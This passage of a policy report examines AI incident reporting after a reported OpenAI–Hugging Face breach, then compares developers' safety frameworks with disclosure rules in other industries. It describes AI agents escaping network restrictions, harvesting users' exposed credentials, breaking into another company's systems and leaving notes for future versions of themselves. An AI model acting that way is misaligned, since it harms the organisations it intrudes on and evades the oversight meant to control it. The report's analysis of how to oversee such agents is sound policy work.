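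Branch (2026) complains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that developers largely decide how to disclose incidents and what information reaches the government. The independent investigation shows how that discretion can shape even a candid account. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, and METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The escapes in May, the June alert and the compromised server all fell outside that period.

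The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, demanded records of any earlier intrusion by OpenAI's models and of notes that agents had apparently left for future versions of themselves. A reporting law could require this kind of information in a second, fuller report due some weeks after the first notice.

METR has proposed something similar for outside investigators. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a narrow early investigation could give the public the basic facts quickly. A later, deeper investigation would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, searches of the training data, and permission to run the models and reproduce what they did. SB 53's reporting form requires only a short description, so it would supply very little of this.

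### Telling the victims

Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, incident reports go to officials. An organisation attacked by an AI agent may need the information sooner than officials do, and can often do more with it.

A warning in May might have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, OpenAI agents found six Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and used them to create a repository on the site. On 10 July, an agent found 14 more in a public dataset. If Hugging Face had known in May that agents were collecting its users' credentials, it could have searched its public datasets for others and cancelled them. The agents might still have found another way in. OpenAI could also have given this warning only if the team that noticed the internet access had checked what the agents were doing online. A duty to notify victims would have given that team a reason to check.

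In the Australian case, a report to the US Commerce Department or to California would not inform the Australian government, whose citizens' health data may be at risk. American officials could pass the report on, but they would have to decide that it was urgent and find the right person in Canberra. A simpler rule would require the developer to notify any identifiable organisation, in any country, whose systems its model has entered without permission.

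Companies could reasonably worry about sending false alarms or revealing a software flaw before anyone has fixed it. A notice can avoid most of these problems by giving only the dates, the accounts or systems involved, and a contact person. OpenAI already does some of this voluntarily. In late July it said that agents had also used four accounts on four other services in connection with the Hugging Face breach, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners directly.

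### The case against reporting near misses

Except for the breaches, most of the events at OpenAI were near misses, in which an agent got past a control but did no known harm to anyone outside the company. Agents constantly misbehave in small ways, and if a law covered near misses, a cautious company might report every instance to avoid a penalty. Officials could then miss a serious incident among thousands of trivial reports, much as OpenAI's staff did with far fewer.

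Whether reports would overwhelm a regulator depends on which incidents the law covers. Anthropic's monitor blocked about 21,000 actions in August, and no office could usefully read a separate report on each. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If all of those had happened in one year, and each of five developers had as many, they would file about 400 reports a year, or about eight a week. A small team could read those, even if it could investigate only a few.

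A sensible rule would therefore require a prompt report when an agent gets past a restriction on its network access, permissions or monitoring, and only a periodic count of failed attempts. Under such a rule, the agent that tried and failed to get online on 8 May would add one to a quarterly total, while the agents that succeeded by 26 May would require a report within 72 hours. A sudden rise in failed attempts might also show officials that a new model behaves worse than the previous one.

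The other objection is that compulsory reporting could make companies less candid. If any finding could end up in a lawsuit, engineers might avoid writing down their suspicions and lawyers might discourage thorough investigations. California's case strengthens this objection. OpenAI told the attorney general's office about the 80 losses of control, and the office put the number near the front of its complaint. OpenAI published its finding about agents and monitoring in October, and the attorney general was citing it against the company by mid-November.

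But voluntary disclosure has not produced a full account either. By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents, about a third of the number it had given the state. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out for something every major AI laboratory had found.

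That complaint is also an argument for requiring all companies to report. While reporting is voluntary, the company that discloses the most attracts the most blame, and its rivals can stay quiet. If all of them had to report the same kinds of incident, officials could compare companies and might find that one with 80 incidents is typical, or even unusually good at detecting them.

The law could also reduce the legal risk of reporting incidents honestly. It could penalise a company for hiding an incident but not simply for reporting one, as ARI's blueprint would for its filings. It could also keep the report out of civil lawsuits while leaving the underlying logs available as evidence. Aviation regulators have long offered similar protections to pilots who report their own mistakes. These protections should not cover the harm itself, so Hugging Face should be able to sue over a break-in whether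 or not OpenAI reported it promptly.

Employees need protection too, because they may disagree with their company about what counts as an incident. If a member of the team that noticed the escapes in May had wanted to tell the state, SB 53's whistleblower clause might not have covered her job. Even if it had, a few agents exchanging notes about missing files would have been weak grounds for believing that OpenAI was breaking the law or risking a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would not have protected her from dismissal either. A law under which companies report near misses would also need to protect employees who report them in good faith, even if they turn out to be wrong about the danger.

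## How developers kept and changed their voluntary commitments

Frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks more than two years before any US law required them to. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted broadly similar documents. Twelve companies had such a framework by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the website of the research organisation GovAI.

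Anthropic and OpenAI built their frameworks around promises that if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, the company will have certain safeguards in place. Such a promise is most useful when the company defines both the capability and the safeguards in advance, and keeps to them once doing so becomes difficult. For research automation, Anthropic has since rewritten both, and OpenAI did not fully specify the safeguards.

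### What Anthropic promises about automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, gives two ways for its models to cross the threshold for automated research. The first is being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

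In Anthropic's example of the doubling, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. At double the rate, the company would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making each researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly at this threshold. The estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because METR used a different baseline and Anthropic would also have to expect further acceleration.

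For models beyond the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' alignment and public reports on the results, with outside review. But it says it cannot guarantee how safe AI this advanced would be. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. These would require a developer to make a strong argument that even its chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, and to consider whether AI systems had tampered with the evidence.

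Anthropic's public reporting goes further than SB 53, which requires no public reports on purely internal models. The company promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. That includes at least any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks in these areas go well beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days.

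### A moving threshold

The definition of the threshold has changed several times since March 2025.

| Version | Threshold for automated research |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | One level: compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, with a clarification that progress means AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
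| 3.4 (July 2026) | Not crossed if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes |

Before the February change, crossing the lower level would have required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models with goals of their own. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with one that is much harder to reach.

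Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 when it announced the change, as it had promised to do for future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report gave readers much of what an affirmative case would have, but Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case for later models.

Under the July change, models do not cross the threshold if they only offset a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI agents double it again. Research is then going twice as fast as it would without AI, but no faster than before, so the models have not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. This makes sense for predicting runaway progress but less sense for oversight, because people would have just as much of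 the agents' work to check whether or not chips were scarce. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that language.

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post published with the new policy. It had expected that a model reaching a threshold would create agreement about the danger, but the tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had reached one. Governments had moved slowly. A single company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop the most capable foreign intelligence services. If one careful developer stopped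 while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has given another reason for it. As Williams and Freund summarise it, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly measures or even a pause.

How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old pledge was. A footnote in the second version of the policy let the company relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. But many people understood the pledge as binding. One contributor to the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast.

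Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to accept it. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value the Risk Reports, since no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding transparency.

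Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, or if it has not yet contained the risk but has strong evidence that all such competitors have. It warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. Rivals' best models may be internal, so Anthropic would need to know about work that those companies keep secret. Disclosure could make such promises more workable, though confidential filings would help only if the government told companies something about what their rivals had reported.

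Anthropic's record on smaller promises is reasonably good, as far as outsiders can tell. In October 2024 it admitted four lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced a test without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and others were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and removed the fixed safety margin, which it said it could not measure reliably. Anthropic had thus broken its own rules, assessed the breaches itself and then relaxed the rules, though the changes may have been sensible. It now plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it has followed the policy's main procedures,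 but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, which would cover even a research model that never leaves the company.

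OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a capability, but it is unclear when a model would reach the Critical level. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how to distinguish a "superhuman research-scientist" from current models, which already outperform people at some narrow tasks. OpenAI also doesn't define the safeguards that a Critical model would need. According to the critique, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in the technical report on GPT-5.5, while OpenAI had used specialist firms and CAISI for biological and cyber risks. An earlier post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also pointed out that the responses to Critical capabilities were missing.

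That post concerned the April 2025 revision, OpenAI's first since it published the framework in December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had dropped the "low" and "medium" levels and begun to study whether models could conceal their abilities, copy themselves or prevent a shutdown. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. Under the revision, it would consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Both descriptions can be true, because OpenAI clarified what it would do in ordinary circumstances but allowed itself an exception if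 a competitor released a similar model first.

The Hugging Face breach raised the question of whether OpenAI would recognise a model that had reached its Critical threshold. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. In Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach did not cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed "to say much more" about how the threshold worked. The article also included the argument, in OpenAI's defence, that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one giving deep control of an operating system.

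Two weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the day before, and no law required it to publish it. The company tightened its monitoring of the model and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating. This is the best evidence that a voluntary framework can change how a developer handles a model before release. But OpenAI has not shown what it would do if a model reached the Critical level in self-improvement rather than cybersecurity.

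OpenAI said in a September post that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and that the company should not pursue it until it can do so safely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The statement does not cover the partial automation already under way.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed frontier work several times in 2026. Its 18 August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the trial-and-reward stage of training) for its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026),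 OpenAI said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting the company's safety standards required more time.

These decisions slowed OpenAI down and cost it money. Its new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Both companies' actions are serious evidence that companies will sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. Anthropic's delay also suggests that a company can slow down without a standing pledge to do so.

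The pauses are weaker evidence that voluntary commitments can replace rules. OpenAI's came after its agents had broken into another company, and the September halt followed a second escape. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. Its August announcement named the kinds of evidence it wanted before restarting the largest run but set no standard for that evidence. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that the run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had obtained the evidence it wanted.

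An outsider also could not easily tell how much a pause had slowed research, because OpenAI's researchers had moved other models onto most of the chips that the new rules for Astra had freed.

OpenAI did make lasting changes to its methods. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. It described as an aspiration that these documents would be "safety cases", the structured arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced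 safety cases.

OpenAI has used its pause to argue for common standards, because it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories were taking similar precautions. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge for much the same reason. Either company could more easily take precautions if it knew that its rivals had to take them too.

### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

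In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the day California sued it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models when an evaluation needs them. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

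The Apollo agreement is particularly relevant to research automation because it covers whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use and whether OpenAI would have noticed. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

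Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, because they give evaluators access "based on what each evaluation needs" rather than the access an employee has. OpenAI says this is only the first phase, so it could still keep the promise. But when it announced the agreements, it linked them to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's September statement. If a promise exists only in a chief executive's public statement, the company can replace it with a weaker one, and nobody has a formal way to object.

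The accord has a similar weakness. Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump in September. The Associated Press reports that it largely consists of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord covers Meta and Musk's xAI, which do not appear to publish figures on research automation. OpenAI cites it as a reason for hiring its evaluators, so it has probably had some effect. But a company that ignored it would not be breaking any law. The president can press a company that breaks its word, but a future president might choose not to, and neither Congress nor a state attorney general can enforce the accord's terms in court.

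### What a mandate would add

Voluntary disclosure already gives the public some information that the law does not, including Anthropic's Risk Reports on internal models and OpenAI's announcement about Astra. The case for a mandate is that voluntary disclosure varies between companies, and that a company may not keep a promise once it becomes inconvenient.

Each company currently chooses its own measure. Anthropic asks whether AI progress has doubled, while OpenAI refers to a superhuman research scientist, so one company could report crossing its threshold while a rival with equally capable models truthfully denied crossing its own. OpenAI has also published a history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and hopes it will help the industry agree on a common measure. But outsiders cannot verify the scores, because OpenAI calculates them on its own internal code,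 and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that they are hard to compare between laboratories. A regulator could require every company to run the same test on the same text.

A mandate would also apply to companies that prefer to publish nothing. Anthropic thinks oversight of all relevant developers by outside bodies is probably the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability. Both companies already disclose more than most, so uniform rules would cost them less than they would cost their competitors. This gives them a commercial reason to support such rules, whether or not their argument is right.

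SB 53 penalises a company for breaking the promises in its framework but lets it withdraw them if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons on the same day, so it could have dropped its pause pledge in much the same way even if the pledge had been part of the framework that SB 53 enforces. To prevent companies from weakening their commitments like this, a law would need to set its own minimum standards, as ARI proposes.

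A law that punishes broken promises may also encourage companies to promise less. Companies already appear to separate their legal commitments from their more ambitious ones. Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" in its own way in its Responsible Scaling Policy and addresses SB 53's definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI likewise has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers loss of control and the reporting of critical safety incidents. Anthropic calls the goals in its new safety roadmap "not hard commitments". If SB 53 binds a company only to its compliance document, the company can put its most ambitious goals in other documents and miss them without penalty.

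Companies weakened their promises under the voluntary system too, mainly because of competition. OpenAI loosened its framework five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping its pledge do not include fear of penalties. It would therefore be unfair to blame the law for these changes.

Karnofsky's point about incentives is a more serious warning for lawmakers. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also require a review, which may be private. In August, the company's central estimate was that AI was speeding up research by a factor of just under two. METR reviewed the report anyway, but a less cooperative company would have had good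 reason to keep its estimate below the threshold. A law whose duties began only when a company declared that it had crossed a threshold would create the same incentive.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this by requiring companies to report facts instead of making promises. Under SB 53, a company can reduce its legal risk by committing only to have people review its agents' code "where appropriate". If the law required the company to report what share of that code people had reviewed in the last quarter, it would have to give the same figure however vaguely it worded its commitment.

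## What mandatory disclosure did in other industries

Nobody can yet test whether requiring AI developers to disclose figures on research automation would change their behavior. The state laws are too new, and they cover so few companies that researchers would have no similar group for comparison. Other industries offer better evidence because disclosure rules covered only some mines, water suppliers and states, or covered some earlier than others.

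### Mine safety

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. Congress responded in that year's Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks and financial markets, by requiring companies registered with the SEC to include their mines' serious safety citations in their quarterly and annual reports. Most of these companies also had to tell investors within four business days if an inspector issued an imminent danger order. A government website had carried the same safety records since 2000, so the law only put the information where more people would see it.

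*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared changes at 2,726 mines whose owners were subject to the rule with changes at 23,533 mines whose owners were not. This comparison is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule, and their trends had not differed significantly before it. After the rule took effect, citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell, which raised costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

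Investors seem to have been part of the reason. A company's shares lost 0.41% on average around the announcement of an imminent danger order, and mutual funds cut their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investing. Executives also had to sign off on their companies' safety records every quarter, which may have made them more attentive to safety.

Christensen and colleagues checked whether public anger over the disaster that prompted the law had frightened listed companies more than private ones. They compared the two groups after a 2006 safety law that also followed mining deaths but applied to every mine, and found no difference. Inspectors might also have gone easier on a mine once they knew that investors would read about it, but that would not explain fewer injuries. If inspectors had been downgrading serious citations, minor ones, which companies did not have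 to disclose, would have risen, and they did not.

Burton (2016) argues in *How Dodd–Frank Mandated Disclosures Harm, Rather than Protect, Investors* that the mine rule and similar provisions harm investors. The senator who wrote the mine rule wanted to protect miners, so harm to investors does not show that it failed. Christensen and colleagues leave open whether the extra safety was worth the lost output.

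### Drinking water

The effect on drinking water appears to have been larger. Since 1998, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report that lists any violations of drinking-water standards. The smallest suppliers need only provide the report on request, those with more than 500 customers must publish it, and those with at least 10,000 must mail it. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that those that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30% to 44%.

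Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis with 46,900 suppliers across the country, since one state could be unusual. They matched suppliers that had to publish reports with similar suppliers just small enough to be exempt. The suppliers that had to publish had averaged 0.127 health-related violations a year beforehand. Their average fell by 0.023, while the exempt suppliers' average rose by about 0.016. The difference of 0.039 implies a raw effect of about 31%. The full statistical model gives about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least four years. The researchers found little reliable evidence that mailing the report or posting it online reduced violations further.

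The reason the reports worked is less clear. Customers can't easily switch to another water supplier. If customers or voters were applying the pressure, suppliers might have responded differently in richer, better-educated or more Democratic areas, but Baker and colleagues found no sign of this. They think the most likely explanation is that preparing the reports led suppliers to improve their own processes, though they had no data on those processes to test this. Suppliers already knew about their violations before 1998, because they reported them to regulators.

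The violation data are seriously unreliable. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on only 76% of health-related violations and about 16% of failures to monitor the water or report the results. If suppliers that had to publish also became better at hiding violations, for example by choosing when to take samples, some of the 33% drop is not real. In earlier work, Bennear had found evidence of suppliers timing their samples this way.

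### Data breaches

Every US state now requires companies to tell people when their personal data has been stolen. Such a law could reduce identity theft because the people affected can cancel cards or freeze their credit, and because companies may spend more on security to avoid an embarrassing announcement. The states passed their laws between 2003 and 2018, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not have one yet.

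Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009. Their earlier results were weaker. An abstract posted to the BreachExchange mailing list reported no statistical evidence of an effect in data up to 2006, and Schneier wrote in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that they estimated a 2% reduction after adding another year of data. The laws may have needed time to work, or the result may be sensitive to the years included. The figures also come from victims' complaints, and Romanosky and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of victims did not know how the thief got their data.

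Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in misuse of the data over the longer term. The first result is hard to interpret because a disclosure law reveals breaches that companies would have kept quiet, so the recorded number can rise while the true number falls. AI incident reports would have the same problem, and a jump in the first year of a reporting law would be weak evidence that agents were behaving worse. The result on misuse is stronger evidence against the laws because it depends less on what companies choose to reveal.

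The laws also differ in ways that an average hides. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effect of each provision separately. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a mix of states without it, weighted to match the adopting state's earlier record.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Notice to the people affected (the basic law) | −5.6% |
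| Notice to a state regulator, usually the attorney general | −9.6% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| A fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| A right for victims to sue | −3.4% |
| Coverage of encrypted data | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

The second row is the closest evidence in this literature on filings with a government body. Kesari concludes that it helps to inform organisations with more expertise and resources than an ordinary consumer. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff reached different conclusions from his about deadlines, encryption and the low-risk exemption, but it also found that notice to regulators helped. However, the affected people in these states received notices too, so the estimate shows what happened when officials were informed as well as the public. A confidential filing would inform only officials.

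The last row is relevant to the argument about reporting near misses. People who receive a notice about every trivial breach may stop reading them, though Kesari can't rule out that more notices simply led more people to report identity theft. Regulators, unlike consumers, can sort the reports they receive, but the result is still a reason to keep trivial events out of urgent reports.

Customers may not punish a company even for a very large breach. In September 2014 the home-improvement chain Home Depot acknowledged that hackers had stolen 56 million card numbers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) studied 302 Home Depot shops over 20 weeks. It compared shops within three miles of a Lowe's, the chain's main rival, with shops farther from one, because angry customers near a Lowe's could easily switch. It found no drop in sales. The sales estimate is imprecise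 and does not rule out a fall of up to about 16%, but the estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The data cover only debit-card purchases handled by one bank. Even so, it would be unwise for a disclosure law to rely on customers leaving.

### Who decides what is material

In July 2023 the SEC adopted a rule requiring listed companies to publicly describe a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety.

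Companies soon used the rule to report incidents they had not found to be material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that state-backed hackers had read some of its executives' emails, but said the attack had not had a material impact on its operations. Other companies filed similar reports, perhaps because they feared a penalty for not reporting more than they feared embarrassment. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then the SEC's head of corporation finance, asked companies to use a different section of the form for incidents they had not judged material, so that investors could distinguish them from material ones.

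Banking groups petitioned the SEC to repeal the incident rule in May 2025. They argued that it forces companies to disclose attacks before they understand them, and that criminals exploit it to pressure victims. They had some grounds for the second complaint. In November 2023, a month before companies had to comply, a ransomware gang announced that it had reported one of its victims to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack.

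The evidence on this rule, mostly filings and complaints, shows that companies disclose more and disagree about what counts as material, but it doesn't show that their security has improved. The mine rule avoids this dispute because it has no materiality test. A government inspector issues the order, and the company must disclose it whether or not it considers the order important. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, the developer first judges whether an agent's deception materially increased catastrophic risk. ARI's proposed four-day filing also has a materiality test. A regulator could get closer to the mine rule by naming events that developers must always report, such as an agent disabling a monitor.

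### Misreported pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register dating from the late 1980s, is perhaps the most cited success of mandatory disclosure. Plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must report what they release, and the government publishes the figures. Romanosky and colleagues summarise early findings that companies named in the first published data lost about 0.3% of their market value that day, and that those whose shares fell furthest later cut their reported emissions the most.

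Plants' self-reported emissions can be inaccurate. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reported air pollution with readings from government monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match drops in the measured concentrations. The paper also tested the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many natural collections of data, in which about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented or carelessly estimated numbers often depart from this pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit it.

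Neither test proves fraud, because a monitor also picks up pollution from cars and from plants too small to report, and bad estimates can look much like invented ones. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* that reporting of lead emissions became more accurate. But the register's totals probably overstate how much cleaner the air became.

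Publication does not guarantee that anyone checks the figures. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, once sent a reporter to Portland because the register indicated dangerous, cancer-causing emissions there. This turned out to be untrue, although the figures had been on a public website without causing public outcry or enforcement action.

De Marchi and Hamilton could test the plants' reports only because the government ran its own monitors. Five AI developers would file far too few numbers for a first-digit test, so an examiner would need an independent record to check each filing against. Scheduling logs are the obvious candidate, but the developers keep those too.

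### Two voluntary schemes

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, after the Bhopal disaster in India damaged its reputation. Members of the industry's trade association promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbours. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), found that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. They concluded that such a scheme is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can enjoy the reputation of membership without following the codes.

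The companies that joined Responsible Care may have differed from the rest in ways that the comparison missed, and King and Lenox relied on the flawed Toxics Release Inventory. The industry replied that the criticism was out of date. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme had by then replaced its codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security scheme with outside verification. By making those changes, the industry partly conceded the point. Companies' voluntary AI frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care, except that SB 53 now penalises companies for breaking some of their promises.

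The voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System has done much better. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent it confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976, and in recent years it has received roughly 100,000 a year. The reports go to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, will generally not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes do not qualify.

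A pilot therefore benefits from reporting, while a company that voluntarily publishes an AI incident mostly gets bad press and perhaps a lawsuit. The number of reports can't show how common a hazard is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. A large number also doesn't prove that the scheme prevents crashes, and no comparable country or airline without the scheme provides a clean comparison.

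The system would be hard to copy for AI companies, because removing a name does little to hide which of five developers filed a report. It might work better for their employees. A laboratory has hundreds or thousands of researchers who could report an agent that got around its restrictions, and an independent body could collect their reports and share the patterns without identifying anyone. This would also capture events that the company had decided were not incidents.

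### The case against mandated disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers use disclosure far too often and that it usually fails. Lawmakers like it because it costs the government little and offends few people. But most people do not read mortgage papers, medical consent forms or terms of service, and many who try can't understand them. Each new disclosure leaves people with less attention for the others. Simplifying the forms seldom helps much, because the decisions themselves are complicated. A disclosure law can also let lawmakers feel that they have dealt with a problem that needed a stronger rule.

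Most of this argument is about ordinary people facing an unfamiliar choice, so it has little force against a filing for specialists whose job is to read it. The last part applies fully, because a legislature that requires quarterly figures on research automation could easily conclude that it has regulated the automation itself.

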